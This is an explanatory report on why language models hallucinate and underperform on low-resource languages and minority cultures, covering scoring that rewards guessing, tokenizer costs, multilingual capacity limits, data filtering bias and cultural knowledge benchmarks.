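Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. Each birthday has 364 false dates for every true one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated, and pretraining normally keeps it small. If a model has no information about a set of birthdays, it will be wrong about half the time when sorting true dates from false ones. Its error rate when writing those birthdays must then be close to 100%.

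They also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many never appeared. If one birthday in five appears only once, about one in five of the next birthdays to come up will probably be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a simpler version of this bound.

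The bound doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished chatbot, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would make none. But that model would predict text very badly. People who don't know a village's custom seldom publish a page saying so, which means that pretraining text contains few examples of people admitting ignorance.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. Usually a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure, so developers who choose models by their scores will favor guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent tests that give no credit for expressing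 uncertainty.

Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes subtracting points for errors and giving zero for "I don't know". If the penalty is c points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)c on average, so guessing beats saying "I don't know" only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a model has narrowed the mayor of 1923 down to 32 surnames, a guess scores 0.03 points on average under the usual scoring and −0.94 with a one-point penalty.

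### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind. The test covers business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of guessing wrongly:

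wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 (percentage right minus percentage wrong) implies that it got about 22% wrong, a rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies about 59% right and 5% wrong, with the rest partial or unanswered.

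Rates have fallen quickly in some model families. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* put Gemini 3 Pro at 88% on an earlier version of the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. This supports the argument that guessing depends heavily on how developers train and score their models. However, a model that keeps its rate very low by often declining to answer may also decline when it could have recalled the answer.

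Getting better at abstaining would help a model little with the five unusual villages. A model that knows only the district's usual custom has a 95% chance of being right about any village it can't tell apart from the others. Guessing would therefore score better on average than abstaining, unless a wrong answer lost more than 19 times the points a right answer earned. It would be more useful to answer that most villages in the district follow form A but a few differ. On a test that asks for one village's custom, that would probably count as a partial answer at best.

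## What happens to languages with little text?

Nearly all the experiments described so far used English. A village whose people write in Amharic or Gujarati has a further disadvantage, because those languages make up only a tiny part of the web text that models learn from.

### Speakers and web pages

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reported in August 2026 that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Languages of poorer countries can have hundreds of millions of speakers but little text online. Such comparisons usually draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. In the table below, the first three rows come from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). The last two come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, which AI software compiled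 from a 2026 crawl.

| Language | Share of the world's people who speak it | Share of web pages | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 45% | 2.4 |
| Spanish | 6.9% | 4.2% | 0.6 |
| Chinese (Mandarin speakers) | 15% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Gujarati | 0.8% | 0.0127% | 0.015 |
| Amharic | 0.4% | 0.0046% | 0.010 |

English has more than 200 times as many pages per speaker as Amharic. The true ratio is probably higher, since the speaker figures in the last two rows include only native speakers.

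Hindi accounts for 7.6% of YouTube videos, and 7.6% of people speak it, yet it isn't among the seven languages that the World Bank lists separately for the web. Hindi speakers evidently publish a lot online, but much of it is video, which training data taken from web pages doesn't include.

Most languages don't appear in these statistics because Common Crawl labels each page with software that can identify only 160 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. *DCAD-2000* (2025) contains text in 2,282 languages, but only 155 of them count as having a high or medium amount. *Opportunities and Challenges of Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, a survey by Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2024), reports that about 40% of the world's languages face extinction, and many have fewer than 1,000 speakers.

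A language's small share of the training text also makes its best-known facts rare there. Suppose a poet's birthplace appears on one in every 10,000 Amharic pages. If the training text followed the web shares above, the birthplace would appear on one in every 217 million pages overall, while a fact equally common among English pages would appear on one in 22,000. The threshold experiments suggest that whether a model learns a fact depends on the fact's share of the whole text. If so, a fact that every Ethiopian schoolchild knows could be as hard for a model to learn as the history of an English village. Developers can reduce the problem by giving languages with little text more than their natural share, and a model may also combine what it learns from different languages.

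### Three ways to fail a speaker of Amharic

A model may know Amharic poorly and misread the question or write an answer that no native speaker would write. It may also understand the question and have learned the answer from English pages, but be unable to produce it in Amharic. Or the answer may exist only in Amharic text that the model learned too little from.

Translating the question into English would often get around the first two problems. It would not help with a fact that nobody has written down in English, unless the model had learned that fact from the Amharic text.

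### The price of a sentence

Some of the disadvantage comes from the tokenizer, before the text reaches the weights. Software builds the tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text by merging frequent sequences of characters into single tokens, while rare sequences stay split into shorter ones. If the sample contains hardly any text in some script, the tokenizer may have to represent that script's letters as individual bytes.

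The English sentence "I want water" typically becomes three tokens, one for each word. In Amharic it is ውሃ እፈልጋለሁ, which has eight letters, and computers store each letter as three bytes. A tokenizer with no entries for the script would need one token for each byte. That is 24 tokens for the letters and one for the space, more than eight times as many as in English.

Real tokenizers do somewhat better. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compares 20 African languages with English, mainly on about 2,000 professionally translated sentences. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median language took 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. The ratio was 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. Somide describes these ratios as the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning, but that is only true if both languages use the same number of words. Amharic fits "I want" into one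 word. In the example above, it needs 8.3 times as many tokens as English for the sentence but 12.5 times as many per word, so the published figure for Amharic probably overstates how many extra tokens it needs.

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing whole sentences. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but fewer than half as many as English with the older BERT Multilingual tokenizer. A count this low may mean that most of the text was lost, because some older tokenizers replace any word they can't represent with a single token meaning "unknown".

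The number of tokens a language needs depends heavily on the tokenizer. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with those of the open models Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Yoruba had the highest ratio of the languages tested with GPT-4o's tokenizer, even though it uses the Latin alphabet. One likely reason is its many accents and dots.

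Sometimes the cause is a software fault. Scripts such as Devanagari, which Hindi uses, write many vowels as signs attached to a consonant. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a defect in the step that splits text before tokenization. The defect affects these scripts but not Latin, Cyrillic, Chinese or Korean text. Developers can easily mistake the result for a shortage of data and spend their budget collecting more text, which can't fix it.

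Extra tokens raise users' bills and waiting times, and less of their text fits into a prompt. It is harder to establish whether the model also learns less. In *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream*, Kamali (2026) argues that it does, because badly placed cuts force the model to use capacity on reassembling words. The Turkish word "evlerden" (from the houses) consists of "ev" (house), "ler" (plural) and "den" (from). Cutting it into "ev", "lerd" and "en" also produces three tokens, but hides both endings. Kamali acknowledges that no single study has traced the whole path from bad cuts to worse reasoning.

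*The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) reports that Lundin and colleagues found lower accuracy in African languages whose words took more tokens. But a language with little text tends to get both a poor tokenizer and too little training, so we can't tell from this correlation how much harm the tokenizer does by itself.

### Languages competing for capacity

A model that learns many languages has to fit them all into the same weights. Because its capacity is limited, adding languages can make it worse at each one. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau et al., 2020) drew attention to this problem, which became known as the "curse of multilinguality."

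Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how strong the curse is. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using a collection of web text in more than 400 languages. Their formula for the loss on one language is

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the tested language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last term is the loss due to limited text.

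They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Because φ is positive, each added language leaves less capacity for the others. Each language also needs slightly less text of its own (ψ is negative), since the model learns something useful from the rest. Going from 10 languages to 100, with the same model and the same amount of text per language, would raise the capacity term by 29% and lower the text term by 9%.

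A developer can compensate with a larger model. Longpre and colleagues calculate that covering four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. By the same formula, covering ten times as many languages would take about 1.7 times as many parameters and 5.3 times as much text.

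This makes the curse look mild, but the calculation assumes that every language has the same amount of text, and it ignores the effect of repeating text. Amharic has less text than French. In the experiments on single languages, Hindi and Swahili ran short of new text, and training on the same pages again helped less and less.

The formula also predicts only the average loss, which can hide what happens to rare facts, as it did in Lu and Zhang's low-precision training. Nobody seems to have measured whether adding languages has a similar effect.

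### When related languages help

To see which languages help each other, Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on a single language with models trained half on that language and half on another. The single-language model trained on 42 billion tokens. If the two-language model needed T billion tokens to reach the same loss, the pair's score was

score = 2 − T/42

A score of zero means that the other language neither helped nor hurt. In that case, the two-language model needed 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them in the language being tested. The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training results.

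Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. But on average, languages interfered with each other, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. These scores include the effect of languages competing for the model's capacity. The formula for many languages counts that effect separately, so the scores don't contradict its result that a model can use what it learns from one language in another.

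One language often helped another without benefiting in return. English gained less from other languages than they gained from it, and it lost the most efficiency when models were trained on many languages. A developer whose customers mostly write in English therefore has a reason to keep other languages' share of the training text small. Urdu and Pashto scored badly with every language they were paired with. Everyday spoken Urdu is close to Hindi, but the two use different scripts, which may partly explain Urdu's low scores.

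For a language with little text, continuing to train a multilingual model usually works better than training a new one from scratch. In these experiments, training from scratch gave better results only after between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and few low-resource languages have close to that much text.

### Facts that stay in one language

The actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. Many German pages mention this, but few in other languages do. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses facts like this one to test whether models can use what they learned in one language to answer a question in another.

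The 384 questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, had at least 100 views in 2023 and concerned something of local interest. Each question was translated into the other 11 languages, and people checked every stage. A model succeeds at transfer if it answers correctly in both the original language and another one. The overall score is the success rate across all questions, while the "transfer" column below gives the rate among questions the model could answer in the original language. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the share of questions the model could answer in the original language.

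| Model | Right in the original language | Transfer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 23.5% | 2.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Judging from the published totals, these scores seem to count the original language as one of the 12 targets, where success is automatic. Without it, transfer would fall to about 62% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 10% for Olmo 2. When asked in another language, the best models of early 2025 thus missed more than a third of the local facts they got right in the original language.

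Facts transferred more easily between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred all the facts it could recall in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin alphabet, but only 23.5% of those it could recall in Portuguese to Japanese. (There were only 16 German questions, so the perfect score means little by itself.) Transfer was also easier from Hindi (79% on average) than into it (60%).

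Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family learned more facts, but beyond 14 billion parameters, a fivefold increase in size improved the transfer of those facts by only about 7 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 3, where increasing size mostly improved storage and many stored facts remained hard to recall.

Hints helped Gemini 2.0 Flash recover some of the missing answers. It scored 34.5% overall with the question alone and hardly more when told that it could use knowledge from other languages. Naming the right language raised its score to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%. With the original passage in the prompt, it scored 94.3%. The model could evidently read one language and answer in another, so most of its errors came from failing to find the fact in its weights. A title can reveal part of an answer, so not all of the gain from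 that hint was recall.

Goldman and colleagues could only assume which languages each fact appeared in during training. They supported the assumption with a second set of questions about popular articles, which gave similar results. All 12 languages in the study have large Wikipedias compared with Amharic's, and a model would probably do worse in a language it has barely learned.

### Facts that English pages leave out

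A model can't learn a fact from English text if the fact is missing from that text. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 300 English Wikipedia biographies of women with articles about the same women in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani, using a collection built for the purpose called CLAW-4L. Software split each article into separate claims and looked for matches.

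The English articles contained about 31 claims on average, and those in the other languages about 89. The English articles fully covered 13.9% of the claims in the other languages. Another 26.2% added detail to something in the English article, 11.4% conflicted with it, and 48.6% were missing from it.

These percentages don't describe Wikipedia as a whole. The researchers deliberately chose women whose article was longer in the other language, and the software made more mistakes with Azerbaijani than with French. But the collection shows how much an English article can leave out about a person. Someone reading only that article would have little reason to suspect that a much fuller one exists in Azerbaijani.

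CLAW-4L gives models both articles in the prompt, so it doesn't test what they remember. Open models still struggled to combine the articles. About 29% of the claims in their expanded English biographies contradicted the two articles or lacked support in them, and results were worse for Azerbaijani than for French or Chinese. The training text of a multilingual model may have included the Azerbaijani article too, though perhaps not often enough for the model to learn it. Olmo 3 would mostly have missed it, because its developers kept only web documents with English text.

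### How far the gap has closed

Leading models now handle some low-resource languages well, at least on easy tasks. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared several models on 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English, but did noticeably worse in Yoruba and Wolof. Amharic is among the languages that need the most tokens for the same text, so a high token count doesn't prevent a model from understanding a language reasonably well. Translating into African languages was much harder than identifying a text's topic, which may require recognizing only a few words.

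*AfriGuard* (October 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, identifying what kind of harm, if any, was involved in requests written in ten African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 averaged an F1 score of 54%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 50%. F1 scores fall both when a model misses cases and when it raises false alarms. Nearly all models scored higher on English translations of the same requests. When the models only had to say whether a request was harmful, the strong ones kept much of their English performance, while smaller models built for this kind of screening did far worse.

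The gap therefore seems to have narrowed most for broad understanding of the larger African languages and less for writing and fine distinctions. Neither study covers Indigenous American languages or tests knowledge of local facts. Coverage of very small languages is also erratic. Zhong and colleagues note that GPT-5 can work with Manchu but isn't accurate in Istro-Venetian, a regional language of the northern Adriatic, while the reverse is true of the translation system NLLB.

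Poor performance may also discourage people from using AI. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the share of AI users in countries with low-resource languages was about 20% lower than expected from their economies and populations.

### Translated tests

High scores in a small language can give a misleading picture of what a model knows. Developers often test models in other languages by translating MMLU, a set of English exam questions on 57 subjects. Because some of these subjects, such as US history, are about the United States, a model needs to know a lot about that country to do well on the Yoruba version.

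Singh, Romanou and colleagues had 200 people review 2,850 of the questions for *Global MMLU* (2024). The reviewers judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among questions tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1%, or about four questions, concerned African culture. Among those tied to a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The questions on moral scenarios are about "moral standards in the US".

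The researchers compared 14 models on versions of the test in 42 languages. The models' rankings changed more on the culturally sensitive questions (an average of 5.7 rank changes) than on the others (3.4). Some of that difference may be chance, because there were fewer sensitive questions. Separating the two groups shows whether a model's score depends on Western knowledge, but removing the American questions doesn't add any Nigerian ones. Training on more American law could raise a model's score on translated MMLU in Yoruba and still leave it unable to answer questions about the user's own town.

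## What happens to the knowledge of minority cultures?

Egyptians and Moroccans both use Arabic, but language models are much less accurate about daily life in Morocco than in Egypt. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 everyday questions about both countries. In Arabic, it answered 65% correctly for Egypt and 31% for Morocco. The gap was smaller in English, at 58% and 43%, but it remained, so the language of the question can't fully explain it.

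The model has probably learned less about Moroccan life, either because the training text contained less about it or because training failed to store what was there.

### Knowledge that never reaches the web

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *BLEnD* that training text answers questions about everyday life, such as what people usually have in their backyards, only for a few heavily documented regions like North America. They didn't search any training text to confirm this, but it is plausible, because people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows.

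Oral knowledge is less likely than written knowledge to reach a model, and some communities deliberately keep ceremonial knowledge off the web. Other knowledge exists only on paper, for example in old newspapers that no library has scanned. Badhe and colleagues note that models do worse on history that people rarely discuss today, especially the history of communities whose records were digitized late or unevenly.

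Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked at where and when the pages in C4 appeared. C4 is a training collection of English pages from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl. The researchers estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 or later. About half were on servers in the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted about three pages for every 10,000 hosted in the United States. Many websites rent servers abroad, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.

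For *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues had an AI model label the places described in 860,000 documents from CulturaX, a web collection in 80 languages. Only one of the 50 locations that appeared most often in documents with cultural content was African. India came first, perhaps because the researchers took about 10,000 documents from each language other than English, and India has many languages. This sampling gave small languages far more weight than they would have in real training, so Africa's share of real training text may be even lower. Sahu and colleagues also point out that a little-documented place is often described mainly in a little-documented language. In their sample, 73% of the Amharic documents with cultural content and a known location were about Ethiopia.

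Researchers can't identify knowledge that is missing altogether from a web collection by studying the collection alone. They would first have to record the knowledge from the people who hold it, then search the collection for it.

### What filters remove

Developers filter web pages before training because many contain spam, pornography or broken text. C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

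Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also used software trained on tweets to recognize dialects, so they could compare how often the list removed different kinds of English. It deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

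But African American English was already scarce in C4 before the word list was applied, so the list wasn't the main reason. The software assigned 0.07% of pages to that dialect after filtering, and the deletion rate implies a share of only about 0.11% before the list. Few such pages may have existed, or earlier filters may have removed them. The software was trained on tweets, so it may also miss the dialect in longer texts.

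Other filters try to keep good writing instead of deleting bad words. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages recommended on Reddit from random web pages, and favored pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers (*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022).

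Other things being equal, newspapers in entirely rural counties scored about 7 percentage points lower than those in entirely urban ones, and scores were 1 point higher where local house prices were twice as high. These differences add up, but all the school and neighborhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces about holidays and clothes scored 6 points lower than those about food, and writing in the first or second person lowered scores by another 5 points. Food, clothes and holidays are a large part of what people mean by a culture, and members of a culture often describe them in the first person. The filter would therefore probably have put many minority accounts at a disadvantage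 even if the writer's identity had no effect on the score. It didn't favor accuracy either, since reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same.

Quality filters now probably remove far more text than filters for harmful content do. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that classifiers for harmful content removed less than 1% of sentences, while a quality filter trained to prefer pages recommended on Reddit removed 45%. The quality filter kept 69% of the sentences that other methods had flagged as harmful, but only 55% of sentences overall.

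Recent open pipelines can be very selective, even without an English-only rule like Olmo 3's. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested filters on FineWeb2, a multilingual web collection, and some of its settings kept only 10% or 20% of the documents. That left so little Arabic text that the researchers had to repeat it ten or five times, respectively.

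A strict filter gives the surviving facts a larger share of the training text, which may lift some of them above the threshold frequency. Gu and colleagues got this result by discarding biographies, but they chose which ones to discard at random, while a quality filter selects text by style and subject.

Developers usually judge a filter by testing a model trained on the text it keeps, and those tests may not cover local knowledge. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports clear gains from filtering Romanian text, measured on Romanian translations of three English tests. A filter could delete every page about Romanian village life without lowering those scores. *FineVision* (2025) cites an example from research on captioned images, where keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centered tests but made models worse at recognizing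 other cultures and at serving poorer groups.

Classifiers can also learn to score text by features that nobody intended. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers picked up features such as the length of a text, and that filtering helps mainly by removing the worst pages. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit from a more lenient filter.

Some developers have started to check for cultural losses. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies classifiers built for English to other languages, but its tests include local knowledge and an analysis of regional and cultural bias. Publishing a sample of the deleted pages would also help, because members of the affected communities could then read them.

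### Tracing a model's answers to its training text

Even when pages about a culture survive the filters, a model may learn little from them. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied this with OLMo-7B because they could search its training text. They gave it unfinished sentences about people from 110 countries, such as "My neighbor is South Korean. My neighbor is probably wearing". One of its answers was "kimono", although the kimono is Japanese and the traditional Korean dress is the hanbok.

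The researchers collected 300 answers per country about food and 300 about clothing, then used another model to pick out the items. For each item, they searched the training text for documents that could have taught the model to connect it with a country. They measured how much a document was about that country with

d = log₂(mentions of the country / mentions of all other countries)

A document counted as evidence in either of two cases:

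- d was at least 0, meaning that the country came up at least as often as all others combined, and the country and the item appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other.
- d was between −1 and 0, and the country and the item appeared within two sentences of each other.

They then divided the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mentioned the item. If 1,000 documents mention miso soup and 300 of them count as evidence for Japan, Japan's score is 0.3. Li and colleagues called an item "memorized" for a country if that country's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the countries that had received the item as an answer. (For items given to five countries or fewer, they simply took the country with the highest score, provided that it was above 1/110.)

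The table shows what the model's answers consisted of, averaged over the countries.

| Kind of answer | Example | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, given for at least half of all countries | Chicken, jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Memorized for the country in question | Miso soup for Japan | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Borrowed from another country | Kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Vague version of a memorized item | "Long top" for the Indian salwar | 4.9% | 3.1% |

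When the model did name a specific item, it was usually from another country. Foreign items outnumbered the country's own by almost three to one for food and five to one for clothing.

About 42% of the food answers for Mexico were memorized Mexican items, but none of the food answers for Trinidad and Tobago were memorized local items. Thirteen countries had no memorized food and 65 had no memorized clothing. Countries mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorized items (rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). Items from countries with many documents about their food or clothing also appeared more often in answers about other countries, and answers about countries with few documents about their food included more foods from elsewhere.

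To find out why the model borrowed items from other countries, Li and colleagues checked the topics of documents that mentioned both countries and the borrowed item. Documents that mentioned Japan, South Korea and kimonos were mostly about Asian fashion, art and weddings, so the model may have merged two countries that often appear together. But it also gave "kimono" for El Salvador, where the shared documents covered topics such as martial arts and laptops and can't have taught the model much about either country's clothes.

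A generic answer can be correct. Most people in Seoul wear jeans or a shirt on an ordinary day, and the prompt asked what the neighbor was *probably* wearing, so the 91% figure alone doesn't measure ignorance. The large differences between countries are more informative, since Mexicans also eat generic foods such as chicken.

Some of the items counted as borrowed aren't mistakes. The method counted the hijab as Iranian, so it treated "hijab" as borrowed when the model gave it for Saudi Arabia or Egypt, where many women wear one. It also counted biryani as Indian when the model gave it for Pakistan. The rule makes this likely because it selects countries whose scores stand out. If two countries had equal scores for an item and the rest had none, neither could reach 2.6 standard deviations unless the model had given the item for at least 16 countries. If the model had given an item for only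 six or seven countries, no country could reach the cutoff.

The study also didn't test whether the model could complete sentences about the missing items, so it can't show that they were absent from the weights. The link between documents and memorized items also appeared in a smaller test of a newer 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Larger models have probably memorized more items from each country, but nobody appears to have repeated the whole analysis on one.

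### Facts published for every country

It is hard to separate what a model failed to learn from what was never in its training text. Official statistics offer a partial way around this, because the World Bank publishes the same kinds of figures for almost every country. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 of these figures, including population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions, for about 200 countries. If a is the model's answer and b the true figure, the error is

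|a − b| / max(a, b)

A model that says 30% when the answer is 40% therefore has an error of 0.25.

The models' average error on World Bank figures was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. It was also higher for low-income countries (0.48) than for high-income ones (0.35), and almost every model showed this pattern. Many of these models were probably trained on World Bank tables, so the difference may come largely from how often other pages repeat the figures. When one model could search the web before answering, its error fell from 0.42 to 0.23, and the gap between income groups almost disappeared.

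The error measure may exaggerate the gap. Nearly everyone in rich countries has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" and be nearly right without any information about the particular country. Poor countries also have very low emissions per person, so even a small absolute error produces a large relative error.

Later tests with other kinds of facts also found regional gaps. *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and models did better on places with higher incomes, more schooling and higher human development. The questions come from Wikipedia's summaries of each year, so the test excludes places without such summaries. On *ListQA* (2026), where the answers are lists of facts from Wikipedia, models of all sizes did worst on Africa and Asia. They did at least as well on South America as on richer regions, so wealth isn't the only influence. North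 America supplied 78% of the questions, so a model could improve its overall score without learning more about Africa.

### Questions written by members of the culture

BLEnD tests models on everyday life, which statistics and notable events barely cover. At least two people from each of 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, such as what snack preschool children commonly eat. This produced 500 questions that could be asked about any of the places. Five people from each place then answered them, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs.

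Newer tests cover more groups. Ousidhoum and colleagues extended BLEnD to 33 language-place pairs and published GPT-4.1's results for the new ones. For *CulturalRiddles* (2026), Nguyen, Hu and colleagues had 167 native speakers write 6,191 original riddles about their own communities. One reads, in translation, "I am the Sudanese woman who was nicknamed 'The Gazelle of Al-Masalma'." The answer is Aziza Adam Mandil.

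| Test | Groups covered | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, average of the models tested | 16 | 79% (United States, in English) | 12% (Ethiopia, in Amharic) |
| SemEval-2026 Task 7, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 85% (Singapore, in English) | 31% (Morocco, in Arabic) |
| CulturalRiddles, best models | 62 | 79% (average over all groups) | At most 22% (Lumasaba and Mongondow speakers) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites the gap between the United States and Ethiopia, but those results come from models from 2024 or earlier. CulturalRiddles tested much newer models, which still did badly on Lumasaba, a language of eastern Uganda, and Mongondow, from the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. Riddles require a model to interpret clues as well as recall facts, so low scores don't prove that the models lacked the facts.

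To see how much of the problem was language, Nguyen and colleagues translated the riddles from five of the hardest communities into English. That closed only about a fifth of the gap between these communities and those with plenty of text. Language may account for somewhat more than that, because translation can destroy a clue, but most of the difficulty seems to lie in the cultural knowledge or in using it.

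Automatic scoring probably understates how well models serve some groups. Ousidhoum and colleagues required a model's answer to match a local person's wording, apart from small differences such as accent marks or word endings. Moroccan Arabic has no single standard spelling, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong. For CulturalRiddles, native speakers graded 68,067 different answers by hand, which makes its low scores more convincing. Compared with their grades, exact matching missed many valid answers and changed how the models ranked.

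### A country is not a culture

Li and colleagues call their 110 countries "cultures", so Ethiopia counts as one culture although dozens of peoples live there. A model that could describe only the largest group's dishes would still get credit for Ethiopian food. National scores can therefore hide how poorly a model covers minority cultures, and they may be highest in countries where one group's customs dominate the written record.

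Countries that share a language can still be covered unequally. GPT-4 scored 32 percentage points higher on South Korea than on North Korea in the BLEnD benchmark, although people in both countries speak Korean. In Sahu and colleagues' sample, 32% of Spanish-language documents with cultural content and a known location were about Spain and 13% were about Mexico, which has more than twice as many people.

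Scoring a model by both language and country reveals differences that a single score for Singapore or for Tamil would hide. In Singapore, GPT-4.1 got 85% of questions right in English, 81% in Mandarin, 77% in Malay and 65% in Tamil. For Tamil speakers in Sri Lanka, it got 39%. Nguyen and colleagues also define their communities by language and country, but call the method imperfect.

People within these groups also live differently from one another. When five people answered a BLEnD question about their own country or region, an average of only 3.2 gave the most common answer. Most communities in CulturalRiddles had one or two writers, whose knowledge may differ from that of older or more rural members. Nguyen and colleagues recruited the writers through social media and personal contacts and required some English, which probably made younger, better-connected people easier to find.

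### Accounts by outsiders

Much of the writing about small or colonized peoples comes from officials, missionaries, travelers and scholars. Gururangan and colleagues cite historical research showing that archives have favored the voices of colonizers over those of the people they ruled. They also note that rural people are less likely to edit Wikipedia, which covers rural areas less fully than urban ones. A model trained on such sources may learn an outsider's version of a minority's culture.

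In a hypothetical case, a colonial officer reported in 1890 that the people of a village worshipped an old fig tree, but the villagers say their elders met under it to settle disputes. Three travel books and an encyclopedia repeated the officer's report, while the villagers' account never appeared in print. A model that repeats the officer's claim has reproduced its training text accurately. A test based on the encyclopedia would mark the answer correct, and only a test written by the villagers would mark it wrong.

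A larger model wouldn't help, because it would just be more likely to retain the officer's report. In Fukui's study of writing systems, models overstated the religious role of little-known scripts, and some of these errors may also reflect what outsiders found interesting.

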